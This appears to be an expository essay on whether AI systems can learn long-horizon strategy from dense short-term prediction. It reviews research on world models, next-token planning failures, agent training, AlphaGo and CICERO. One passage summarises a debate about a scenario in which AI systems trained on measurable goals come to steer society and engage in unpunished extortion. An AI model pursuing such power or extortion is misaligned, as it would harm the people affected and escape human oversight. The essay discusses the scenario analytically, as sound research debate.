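# Learning long-term strategy from short-term prediction

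## The problem of slow feedback and the reply from prediction

A machine learning system improves at a task when its output is scored against a standard and a training procedure then adjusts the system towards output that would have scored better. The wait for that score varies enormously between tasks. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, can find out in ten seconds whether its program passes a set of tests. A company that adopts a ten-year strategy has to wait ten years to learn whether it worked, and in that time the agent could run its tests more than thirty million times. When the ten years are up, the board may still disagree about whether the strategy worked, because nobody ran an alternative strategy alongside it.

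Given that difference, many people think a machine mostly can't learn to do well at the company's task, or won't soon. Others think it can learn strategy indirectly, from skills that get fast feedback.

The *horizon* of a decision is the number of steps, or the length of time, between an action and the outcome that matters. *Dense feedback* is a learning signal at every step or nearly every step. *Sparse* or *delayed feedback* comes rarely, or long after the actions that caused it. A task is *verifiable* if a program or a fixed answer can grade the result, as tests grade code. A task is *open-ended* if it has no fixed answer and success depends on many linked decisions in a changing setting. Running the company fits this description fairly well.

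### Training by prediction and training by reward

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers cut a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model takes in the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then computes a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a neural network, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. The procedure repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is already there to check each prediction against. Feedback is very dense because every token yields a correction.

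Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, to act. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the *state*, and uses a rule, called its *policy*, to choose an action based on that state. It then receives a reward, which may be zero at most steps. Training looks for a policy with a high expected total reward, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H, over a horizon of H steps. In the simplest version, the agent plays many episodes, and training makes actions from high-scoring episodes more likely and actions from low-scoring episodes less likely. In chess, the only reward may be the win or loss at the end. A program trained on that reward can learn to give up its queen for an advantage many moves later, but it is hard to tell from one result per game which moves deserved the credit. Many systems therefore also learn a *value function*, which estimates the total future reward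 expected from a state, and use it to grade moves before the game is over. They often learn the value function by *bootstrapping*, which means training an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate by the same learner.

An agent can also use prediction and reward together. A *world model* is a learned predictor of what happens next, given the state and an action. If the predictor takes its own outputs as its next inputs, it generates a simulated future, called a *rollout*. The agent can then make its mistakes in rollouts, where they waste only computing time.

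### The feedback objection

Training corrects ordinary beliefs almost automatically. *AGI Ruin*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why. Yudkowsky writes that there is something like a single answer to what the environment is like, how to find that out, and which outputs lead to which results. A simple training loop pushes any learner towards that answer: "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." A learner with a faulty way of updating its beliefs also makes worse predictions, which increases its loss, and gradient descent repairs the fault. So learners that start with different mistakes should end up with roughly the same accurate beliefs, and roughly the same skills wherever skill depends on such beliefs. Yudkowsky's larger point is about goals, which he thinks get no such correction, but only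 his point about competence matters here.

The feedback objection is that, even granting all of this, a strategist gets very few corrections. Someone who makes ten-year plans sees perhaps four of them through in a career. Each result depends on luck, the economy and competitors' mistakes as well as the quality of the plan. A bad judgement about how rivals will respond in year seven may never cause a loss that anyone can trace back to it. Such a judgement is an *unchecked step*, meaning that nobody checks it against an outcome, in training or in use. Without such checks, nothing makes different learners converge on the same judgement, so two executives can hold opposite theories of their industry for thirty years and both retire well regarded.

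The best-known argument that AI's advantage lies in short-term work is Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They distinguish work that others can judge on its own merits once it is finished, such as a software module, a bridge design or a scientific paper, from work such as a strategy for a company or a country, which has to go into effect before anyone can assess it with confidence. They count picking stocks to maximise next week's return as short-term, and maximising a firm's market value over the next decade as long-term. They conclude that "An AI engineer will be much more useful than an AI CEO." Gradable short-term goals, they argue, suit the way AI is now trained, but as the horizon grows, events become unpredictable and the signal from a late reward fades.

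Barak and Edelman's thought experiment compares an AI adviser with an AI chief executive. The adviser proposes a decision and gives a reason that people can inspect, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and humans decide. The chief executive follows a strategy that might be justified only by an enormous tree of moves and countermoves, and the firm benefits only if it follows the strategy to the end. The board would have to trust the AI blindly, which Barak and Edelman doubt a sensible board would do.

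This establishes less than the feedback objection needs. Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that someone may build an AI that plans over years. They claim only that such a system would have no great advantage over humans who use short-term AI, and they say their claims are not proven. Their sorting of jobs is also less secure than it looks. One reader commented under the essay that science depends on long programmes whose worth nobody can see at the time, such as Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, which had no obvious payoff until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. The same reader observed that plenty of companies look no further than the next quarter. Barak and Edelman concede in a footnote that a bridge's success is long-term, but answer that engineers can test its stability before anyone builds it. That answer seems right, but it shifts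 the distinction from how long a job's horizon is to how soon useful feedback arrives. Engineers get fast feedback on a bridge meant to last decades because they have good *proxies*, early measurements that take the place of a late outcome. The trouble with corporate strategy is then partly a shortage of trusted proxies, which can change.

Barak and Edelman think an AI is unlikely to learn much of its strategy on the job. They estimate that a worker takes in about 5,000 tokens a day, or roughly two million a year, while a future model might train on a trillion, which is about half a million years of a worker's reading. (The essay gives five million, which looks like an arithmetic slip.) Many basic capabilities would therefore be fixed before the system starts work. Token counts are a crude measure, since a worker can learn more from one sentence reporting that a strategy failed than from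 a year of routine email. Still, if the estimate is even roughly right, any long-range competence will have to come mostly from training on short objectives.

### The reply, in four premises

The reply accepts that whole strategies get few corrections and denies that a learner needs many. Human strategists get no more verdicts than a machine would, and if some of them are nonetheless good at it, they must have picked up much of the skill somewhere else. Spelled out, the reply has four premises:

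1. Strategy consists of predicting the consequences of actions, valuing those consequences, and choosing.
2. A learner can acquire each of these parts from dense feedback.
3. The parts can be combined without much long-horizon feedback.
4. The errors of the combination stay within bounds.

The claim that strategy consists of prediction, valuation and choice would be false if strategy also required a fourth skill. The most likely candidate is coming up with options. If a firm's best move is one that nobody has proposed, a planner that perfectly ranks ten proposed moves will not find it. "Choice" could be defined to include inventing options, but then someone would have to show that dense feedback teaches invention. A system that forecasts and values every option it is given better than its rivals do, yet keeps losing to them, would be evidence of a fourth skill.

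Dense feedback looks most plausible for prediction and least plausible for valuation. A forecast of next month's sales can be checked in a month, but no monthly figure shows what a good reputation is worth in the third month of a ten-year plan. A learner could get steadily better at everything that can be checked against monthly figures without getting better at judging what a reputation is worth. If that pattern turned up reliably, the second premise would be false for the part of strategy that arguably matters most.

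Combining the parts is a further step, as an example in the same essay shows. Suppose a language model wrote the word "blah" over and over. The first few repetitions would be very improbable and add a lot to its loss, but after ten or so, each further "blah" would be almost certain and add almost nothing. A system that minimised its total loss over a long passage of its own output might well produce the early repetitions to get the low loss later. Barak and Edelman point out that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, does not do this, because its training only rewarded predicting the next token of text that humans had written. So training on prediction alone does not make a model give up something now to gain more later, which a strategist has to do all the time. Something else has to produce that behaviour, perhaps a search procedure, a value function or a further round of reinforcement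 learning. The premise about combination would fail if the separate parts all tested well but the assembled system still needed thousands of complete ten-year runs, or faithful simulations of them, to learn to use them together.

The premise about bounded errors is more plausible for a planner working in *closed loop*, which observes the result of each step and plans again, than for one working in *open loop*, which carries out a fixed plan without looking. In open loop, *compounding error* grows along a chain because each step starts from the faulty result of the last. If a ten-year plan has one step a month, each step comes out right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the plan, it succeeds about 30% of the time. A closed-loop planner may be able to correct a mistake from month three by month four. The premise would be false if errors kept growing despite replanning, or if the planner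 could not observe any sign of them until it was too late to do anything about them.

The reply needs all four premises, but each may hold only up to some time horizon. A system might plan reasonably well one year ahead but very badly ten years ahead.

### Ngo and Christiano on where long-range skill would come from

Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers, debated much of this in the comments under a post by Ngo, when GPT-3 was still their example of a large language model. The post disputed Christiano's scenario in which systems trained by trial and error on easily measured goals come to steer much of society. Part of Ngo's objection was that some of the behaviour in the scenario, such as extortion that goes unpunished, requires planning over months. He asked how anyone would train a system on a signal about whether a given type of extortion leads to an arrest several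 months later. He thought a narrow system trained on measurable results couldn't learn to plan this way, and that doing so would take reasoning roughly as powerful and general as a human's.

Ngo argued in the comments that developers will probably teach good general reasoning on tasks with short feedback loops and then transfer it to tasks with long ones, because training on real tasks with long loops is very difficult. This is close to the reply from prediction.

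Christiano agreed that this was the key point and admitted that his own account of the scenario had glossed over it. He thought a system trained on 100-day horizons had many plausible ways to cope with 10,000-day ones. It could run a short-term predictor for more and more steps. It could reason deductively about which actions work, since deduction seems to carry over to new facts. If it had learned to group seconds into minutes, and so on up to weeks, it might apply the same procedure to months and years. It could acquire money and other flexible resources today and start again tomorrow with a 99-day policy. Trainers could also lengthen the horizon in stages, from three seconds to thirty seconds to five minutes, to eliminate ways of reasoning that fail over longer periods.

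Ngo doubted that a longer version of a task is still the same task. Reducing reported crime over the next 100 minutes has very little to do with reducing it over ten years. Adding to someone's knowledge over ten minutes means telling them things, while over a year it might mean doing original research. He allowed that prediction could be an exception, because "making predictions" is a natural concept and transfers directly from simulation to reality, though he added that much depends on the type of prediction. That is quite a large exception, since his objection would then apply mainly to the parts of strategy other than prediction.

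Christiano accepted that getting rich in 100 minutes and getting rich in a year are very different problems. But he said the short version is nearly useless, except in something like day trading, where the current market price of one's holdings acts as a strong value function. Developers will therefore push towards horizons long enough to be useful. He argued that tasks with those horizons already involve preparing for the future and gathering flexible resources, so they resemble tasks with even longer horizons.

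Christiano and Ngo also disagreed about data. Christiano took Ngo to be saying that consequences over useful horizons would be far too expensive to train on, and he put the chance of that near 50/50. He thought it quite realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. He noted that training that handles horizons from one second to one month already covers about six orders of magnitude, and that extending it to two years adds only about one more. He expected a one-day predictor to fail at first at predicting 10 or 100 days ahead, but thought it might then improve greatly with moderate further training. Ngo found it plausible that real-world data over long horizons would play some part. But he thought an agent would need robust motivations before such training could help, since otherwise it would never find rewards that arrive so late. He also pointed out that people improve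 things almost entirely through deliberate design and trial and error over days or weeks, because trial and error over a year is so slow.

Christiano's count of orders of magnitude seems too optimistic. Examples become scarcer as the horizon grows, and a two-year plan is exposed to elections, recessions and new competitors that a one-month plan mostly avoids. The historical records also show only the results of the plan people followed, and nothing about the ones they rejected. But his point about further training still holds. A system that needs a few thousand long examples to adjust skills it already has is much better placed than one that must learn strategy from those examples alone, and the premise about combination requires no more than that.

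Christiano framed one form of the disagreement as whether a system's good predictions over one, ten and 100 minutes give much reason to expect good predictions over 1,000 minutes. He called such questions wide open and empirical, and said that optimism about them was fairly common among machine learning researchers. Anyone with a predictor can test the 1,000-minute case, since 1,000 minutes is less than 17 hours.

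## What a model learns about the world by predicting the next step

Whether a one-minute predictor can be extended to 1,000 minutes depends largely on what it learned in training. A predictor that has learned how its situation works can keep using that knowledge as the minutes add up, while one that has only learned habits that happen to fit the next minute will probably fail the first time something unusual happens.

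### Why the loss can reward tracking hidden facts

Added up over a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_N, the next-token loss is

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and p_θ for its probabilities. By the chain rule of probability, this sum equals −log of the probability the model gives to the whole text. A model with the lowest possible expected loss would therefore match the distribution of entire texts, including any long-range plans in them. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, describe this as arguably the most tempting defence of the method. But it applies to a perfect predictor, and training only produces imperfect ones.

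An example shows why the loss can push a model to track things the text never mentions. Suppose a walker starts at the left end of a line with five positions. At each step it goes left, stays or goes right, choosing at random among the moves that keep it on the line. The text records only the moves, not the position. A model that predicts each move from its overall frequency has a long-run loss of about 1.09 per token. A model that works out the position by adding up the moves can rule out one move whenever the walker is at an end, which lowers its loss to about 0.97, the lowest possible. Similarly, a model predicting the next line of a firm's accounts would do better if it tracked how much cash the firm had left, even through pages that never state it.

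However, keeping track of the world's state can improve next-step predictions very little. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts a valid move in more than 99% of positions, although it contains no information about the board. They prove that a model has recovered the rules of such a game if its next-token predictions are exactly right about which moves are allowed, but the example shows that a model can be almost exactly right without having recovered them.

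### Board positions inside an Othello model

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) provides the best-known evidence that real training produces some tracking. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model on transcripts of Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an 8×8 grid and flip the opponent's discs that they enclose. The model received only the sequence of squares played, not the rules or the board. They then trained a *probe*, a small separate classifier, which could recover the contents of the board's squares from the model's internal activations. When they edited the activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match.

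The most-studied version of this model was trained on games of randomly chosen legal moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) points out that it was trained to predict valid moves, whereas a system like AlphaZero is trained to win. The model therefore learned to track the board, but nothing in its training pushed it to learn which moves were good. This is roughly what the reply from prediction implies about a predictor by itself.

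### What a competent agent must contain

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a strategist needs a world model and can't get by on good reflexes alone. The agent in the proof receives a goal and the history so far, and outputs an action. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, for example, it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent.

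The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, the agent must see the state completely, the transition probabilities must never change, and every state must be reachable from every other. The proof also assumes an agent that chooses without randomness. Then anyone who can query the agent's policy can compute an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

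|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices between pairs of goals. Suppose a robot will press a button ten times and must commit in advance to one of two goals: the door opens at most three times, or more than three times. A competent robot picks the more likely one. An observer can estimate the probability that a press opens the door by varying the threshold and seeing which goal the robot picks.

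For an event with P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 when n = 11 and about 0.07 when n = 101, so an agent that is competent at longer goals must have a more accurate model. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P = 0.01, the bound at n = 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability, so the agent might treat the event as impossible. Events about that rare often ruin strategies. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that only pursues goals for the next step need not contain a world model.

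The theorem shows that a competent agent's policy encodes a model of its world. It doesn't show the converse, that a system trained only to predict will become a competent agent, since a good predictor still needs some way to choose actions, such as planning with the predictor. Nor does it show that an agent uses the model its policy encodes. It does support the idea that prediction is an unavoidable part of strategy. It also implies, as Richens and colleagues note, that training a general long-horizon agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world.

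A ten-year business plan violates most of the theorem's assumptions. Rivals hide their intentions, market rules change, and a bankrupt firm can't get back to every earlier state. In a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues found that their method recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed some goals completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to less general agents. These results make the theorem less fragile, but it still shows only that capable agents must have a world model, not that having one makes an agent capable.

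### Taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues tested next-step prediction on the streets of Manhattan, where the true map is known. They turned taxi trips into sequences of an origin, a destination and a list of compass turns, and trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, to predict the next turn. One training set used the shortest routes, a second used the shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and a third used random wandering. The models did very well by ordinary measures. Almost all their predicted turns were legal. On trips that were not in its training data, 97% of the shortest-route model's routes were the shortest possible.

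If two routes end at the same intersection with the same destination, a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. Vafa and colleagues scored three models on this from 0 to 1. The shortest-route model got 0.10, the altered-map model 0.05 and the random-walk model 0.50. The street map they reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Detours made the shortest-route model much less reliable. It produced valid routes 99% of the time without detours, 66% when they replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, and 6% when they replaced 10%.

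*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) changes part of this picture. It found that the random-walk model's activations identify the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. Editing the encoded position made the model turn as if the taxi were somewhere else, so the model was using its map. Its errors came from losing track of the taxi's position. Test trips were typically 32 moves long, compared with about nine in training, and errors clustered late in long rides when the goal was still far away, which almost never happened in training. Artificially strengthening the signal for the true position raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%.

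So the random-walk model had learned a good map but sometimes lost track of its position. The same methods gave much worse results for the models trained on sensible routes. Only 12.7% of intersections passed the 90% test in the shortest-route model and 17.1% in the altered-map model, and almost no detour rides succeeded in either. The original criticism seems to hold for those two models.

That is a problem for the reply from prediction, because records of human strategy look more like shortest routes than like random wandering. They mostly show reasonable moves by people with a goal, and rarely show what happens after a bizarre move. The amount of data might explain some of the gap, since the random-walk set had 91 million sequences and the shortest-route set only 2.9 million. But the altered-map set had 31 million and did no better than the shortest-route set on the test of continuations,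 which suggests that variety matters a great deal. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello, where a model trained on random games handled forced odd moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately, though the championship set was also far smaller.

### Planetary orbits

Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained those shapes with a law of force that also applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns the law that explains them. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions, and its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. They then trained it further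 on a small number of true gravitational forces to predict the rest.

Its force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula to summarise them and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula depended only on the mass of a single body, not on distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions, the search produced Newton's law every time.

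*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) offers a partial explanation. A transformer that saw a long stretch of past positions learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. One that saw only the last two positions learned something like Newton's mechanics, in which two successive positions determine the next. The long-context model had learned real structure, which let it extend an orbit well but captured little about forces. A strategist has to predict the result of an action that nobody in the training data took, and a model that predicts by continuing familiar curves may be no help.

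Vafa and colleagues also found that such models may keep only about as much information as the next prediction requires. When they trained an Othello model further to draw the board, it often drew the wrong board but one with exactly the right legal next moves. Beckmann and colleagues saw a milder form of this in the taxi model. Intersections with the same legal turns had similar representations, though the model could still distinguish them. They think this grouping even helps, because a model that confuses two such intersections can still make a legal turn. Such grouping is more worrying for long-term strategy. Two firms might look the same for the next four quarters but differ in year seven because one has neglected its research, and next-step prediction puts little pressure on a model to distinguish them.

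### The first choice that training skips

A predictor could represent the world accurately and still fail to learn which first step leads to a goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a small task to show this. The model receives a shuffled list of the links in a graph. Several separate paths lead out from a start node, and one of them ends at the goal. The model has to write out the route to the goal. The easy method is to trace backwards from the goal, because each node has only one predecessor.

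During training, the model predicts each node after seeing the correct route up to that point, which is called *teacher forcing*. Once it has seen the first node on the right path, it can find each later node by following the link from the one before. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. The model soon uses this cheat for every node except the first, so it can learn only from its errors on that node. To get the first node right, it must work backward through a whole chain of steps, and one wrong step makes the result no better than a guess, so training has no partial success to build on.

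The models failed in this way. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right route about 1/d of the time, where d is the number of paths, which is as often as guessing would. With five paths of four nodes each, that is 20% of routes. Yet a model that guesses the first node and looks up the other three gets 80% of its nodes right if it is given the correct earlier nodes at each step. Next-token prediction is usually scored this way, so the model would look fairly competent.

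Here the mistake comes at the first step, whereas the familiar worry is that small errors build up over a long output. Two changes to training confirmed the diagnosis. When the models had to write the route backwards from the goal, even models that hadn't trained on other text could learn the task. When Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the revealed part of the answer with dummy tokens, some models learned to look ahead on the easier graphs, though in most cases the models couldn't fit the training data.

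*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports the same failure of next-token training on four sizes of graph. On the hardest, the only model to score perfectly had also been trained to predict the order in which later tokens would appear. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a tree-shaped version in which earlier nodes don't reveal the next one. Next-token training started to produce planning in that version, though training on several future tokens at once worked better. It seems that next-token training can teach a model to look ahead when the data leaves no easier way to lower the loss.

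Written records of strategy give a model many ways to predict the next step that are easier than working out the strategy. If chapter one of a company history says that the firm bought its main rival, the later chapters on merged departments and redundancies are fairly easy to predict. A model could learn to predict all of that and still be guessing about whether the firm should have bought the rival. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that a model can learn planning tasks if its training text spells out the reasoning before the answer. In company records, though, the reasoning behind a decision is often missing, or somebody wrote it up afterwards.

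### Agents that train on what happens next

Agents can generate better data for themselves by acting and recording the results in a transcript that alternates between states and actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that one next-token objective can train both a policy, by predicting the actions, and a world model, by predicting the states.

Models trained only on general text already predict states moderately well. According to *From Word to World* (2025), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right about 57% of the time in a simulated science laboratory described in text, and 73% after seeing three examples. On a simulated shopping site, the models' accuracy stayed in the mid-50s even with examples. Training models specifically to predict states can improve accuracy more. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), rewarding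 predictions close to the true next state raised accuracy from 16.8% to 76.2% in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks.

This reply holds only if agents also act better as a result. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with small open models. At each state in a set of expert demonstrations, they had the model propose alternative actions, carried them out and recorded what followed, including error messages. They first trained the model to predict these next states, which required no rewards or human labels, and then trained it to imitate the expert. In a second method, self-reflection, the model compared the results of its own action with those of the expert's, explained why the expert's was better, and was trained on the explanation.

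The percentages below are success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with eight billion parameters.

| Task | Imitation only | With next-state prediction | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (laboratory tasks) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
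| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Next-state prediction beat plain imitation for all three models on all eight benchmarks, with gains between 0.9 and 18.4 points. The eight-billion-parameter model improved from 63.3% to 78.1% on ALFWorld tasks unlike those in training. When Zhang and colleagues added the same amount of reinforcement learning to each version on three benchmarks, the versions that had first learned to predict states scored higher.

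These are solid gains, though three-quarters of the travel plans still failed. On travel planning, where a good answer has to satisfy many constraints at once, learning to compare the results of actions through self-reflection helped more than learning to predict those results.

*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) separates the contributions of planning and prediction more directly. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, agents that wrote a plan before acting solved 25.6% of puzzles, agents that wrote a prediction of the next state solved 28.9%, and agents that wrote both solved 36.3%. In the same work, training on next states slightly lowered accuracy at first and improved it only after reinforcement learning, so the predictive knowledge was of little use until the agents had learned to apply it.

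It is less clear whether knowledge of the environment produces the gains. Part of the benefit may come from practice with the environment's format and vocabulary, or from another side effect of extra training. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) provides a way to check by using the true next observation as the target in one version of the training and a mismatched observation in another. Repeating Zhang and colleagues' experiments with mismatched next states would show how much of the improvement in the table comes from learning the consequences of actions.

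## What search adds to a predictor

A predictor estimates what will follow an action, but it doesn't choose one. An agent can plan with it by proposing several actions, predicting the state each would lead to, scoring those states, and taking the action with the best score. It then observes the actual result and repeats the procedure from there. To look further ahead, it proposes more actions from each predicted state before scoring anything, which is called *search*. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language-model agents, describes the shallow version as a "propose–simulate–score" pattern.

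### A two-year decision

Suppose a firm has designed a new product. This year it can license the design to a rival, which brings in £30 million, or build a factory, which costs £10 million. If it licenses the design, next year it can make £10 million by selling off its workshop or £5 million by competing with the rival. If it builds the factory, next year it can make £60 million by selling through shops or £20 million by selling online.

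A greedy agent looks only at this year, takes the licence fee and ends up with £40 million. An agent that searches both years finds that building and then selling through shops gives −10 + 60 = £50 million, so it builds. But this plan depends on the forecast for the shops. If they bring in only £45 million, building yields £35 million and the greedy agent does better.

The search also stops after two years, so it ignores that one firm now owns a factory and the other has nothing left to sell. A value function can account for this difference. If it values the firm with the factory at £80 million and the other firm at £5 million, the totals become £130 million and £45 million. The two plans differ by only £10 million in predicted earnings but by £75 million in estimated end value, so a planner with a perfect predictor can still go badly wrong if it scores end states badly.

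The computation needed for search also grows quickly with the length of the plan. With ten options a month, a two-year plan has 10²⁴ possible sequences. A good policy reduces the number to search by proposing only promising actions, and a good value function lets the search stop before the end of the plan.

### AlphaGo in pieces

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) measured how well AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played with different parts removed. AlphaGo is a decade old and later programs have far surpassed it, but these measurements are still useful here. Go has about 250 legal moves per position and games last about 150 moves, so no program can search it exhaustively.

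The first part was a policy network that learned to predict the next move in 160,000 games between strong human players. It predicted 57.0% of moves correctly in positions outside its training data. Training provided feedback on every move and didn't require the result of the game.

Silver and colleagues then trained a copy of this network by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The only reward came at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

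Silver and colleagues used the copy to train the second part, a value network that predicts the winner from a position. They first trained it on human games, but it memorised the results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. All the positions in a game share one result, so 160,000 games provide only 160,000 results to learn from, however many positions they contain. They fixed this by generating 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play. The error on new positions fell to 0.234, almost the same as in training.

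The third part was a fast, crude move predictor, also trained on human games, that predicted only 24.2% of moves correctly. AlphaGo used it for rollouts, playing both sides to the end of the game, where the rules determined the winner.

The search combined these parts. Each simulation started from the current position and repeatedly took the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) ∝ P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

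Here Q is the average score of earlier simulations that tried move a in position s, P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Early in the search, AlphaGo therefore favored moves that a human would probably play, but it kept exploring them only if they scored well. When a simulation reached a position at the edge of the search tree, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout, and used this score to update Q for every move on the path. After the search, it played the move it had tried most often.

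The table gives the strength of each version on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games.

| Parts in use | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network alone, without search | 1517 |
| Search with rollouts | 1457 |
| Search with value network | 1655 |
| Search with value network and rollouts | 2077 |
| Search with policy and value networks | 2177 |
| Search with policy network and rollouts | 2416 |
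| Search with all three | 2890 |

The versions that searched without the policy network used a simpler move predictor instead, so the table probably understates how much search depends on good proposals. Even so, no part by itself came close to the full program. Adding search with both kinds of scoring to the policy network gained 1,373 points, and adding the policy network to that search gained 813.

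The version with the policy network and rollouts learned only from predicting human moves, yet its rating was 2416, far above the 1929 of Crazy Stone, the best rival program. This is weaker evidence than it seems for learning long-term strategy from prediction, because the program scored positions by simulating games to the end. Each processor thread could play about 1,000 rollouts a second from an empty board, and the rules of Go scored every finished game correctly. The program needed no final outcomes in training because it could get a huge number of them in simulation before each move.

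AlphaGo also offers some evidence on whether dense feedback can teach an agent to come up with options. The network that imitated humans guided the search better than a copy made stronger by self-play. Silver and colleagues think this is probably because humans consider a more diverse set of promising moves. But the stronger copy was better for training the value network.

The full program won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and a version running on many machines beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started from random play, learned only by playing against itself, and won 100 games to 0 against an earlier version that had beaten a champion (DeepMind, 2017). Predicting human moves was therefore a helpful shortcut in Go but not a necessary one, although every version still needed finished games.

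### CICERO and the prediction of people

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory. They negotiate in private, then all move at once, and nobody has to keep a promise. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes CICERO, a program from Meta that plays the game. The rules determine what happens once all the orders are known, so the hard part is predicting what the other players will order. A model of people therefore largely serves as CICERO's world model.

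The data came from 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of which included messages, nearly 13 million in all. CICERO's language model learned to predict the messages, and other models learned to predict moves from the board and the conversation. Simple imitation proved brittle, partly because a model can pick up accidental links between what people say and what they do. CICERO therefore assumes that each player wants to do well but also tends to act as humans usually do. It looks for the policy π that maximises

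U(π) = u(π) − λ D_KL(π ‖ τ),

where u is the policy's expected value, τ is the predicted human policy, and D_KL measures how far π departs from τ. If the other players' policies stay fixed, the solution gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's expected value.

Suppose humans in some position stay loyal to an ally 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time. If loyalty is worth 0.4 to the player and attacking is worth 0.6, the formula with λ = 1 predicts an attack 23% of the time. With λ = 0.1, which gives more weight to the player's interests, it predicts an attack 65% of the time. CICERO repeats the calculation over many rounds because each player's best move depends on everyone else's. It then picks a strong reply to the predicted moves, with a small penalty for departing from what its conversations would lead people to expect, and writes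 messages that fit the plan.

The values came from self-play. At each turn, training moved the value model towards the expected values that CICERO's own planner had calculated, a form of bootstrapping. Real scores enter such a process only when a game ends, so it too depends on games that a computer can play to the end with little computation. In a version of Diplomacy without messages, however, a program trained purely by self-play was superhuman with two players but did poorly among several humans, because it had learned conventions that its potential allies didn't share. Bakhtin and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the self-play close to human behaviour. Predicting humans was therefore much harder to replace in Diplomacy than in Go, and business strategy is surely closer to Diplomacy in this respect.

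CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league in 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. It also came first in an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

To test how CICERO's plans affected its messages, Bakhtin and colleagues had experts rate messages written for 126 situations. When the language model was given only the conversation, 76% of its messages were consistent with the plan and 21% were of notably high quality. Adding the state of the game raised these figures to 83% and 29%, and adding the planned moves raised them to 93% and 37%. Planning therefore improved the messages, but the test didn't measure how many games CICERO would have won without it.

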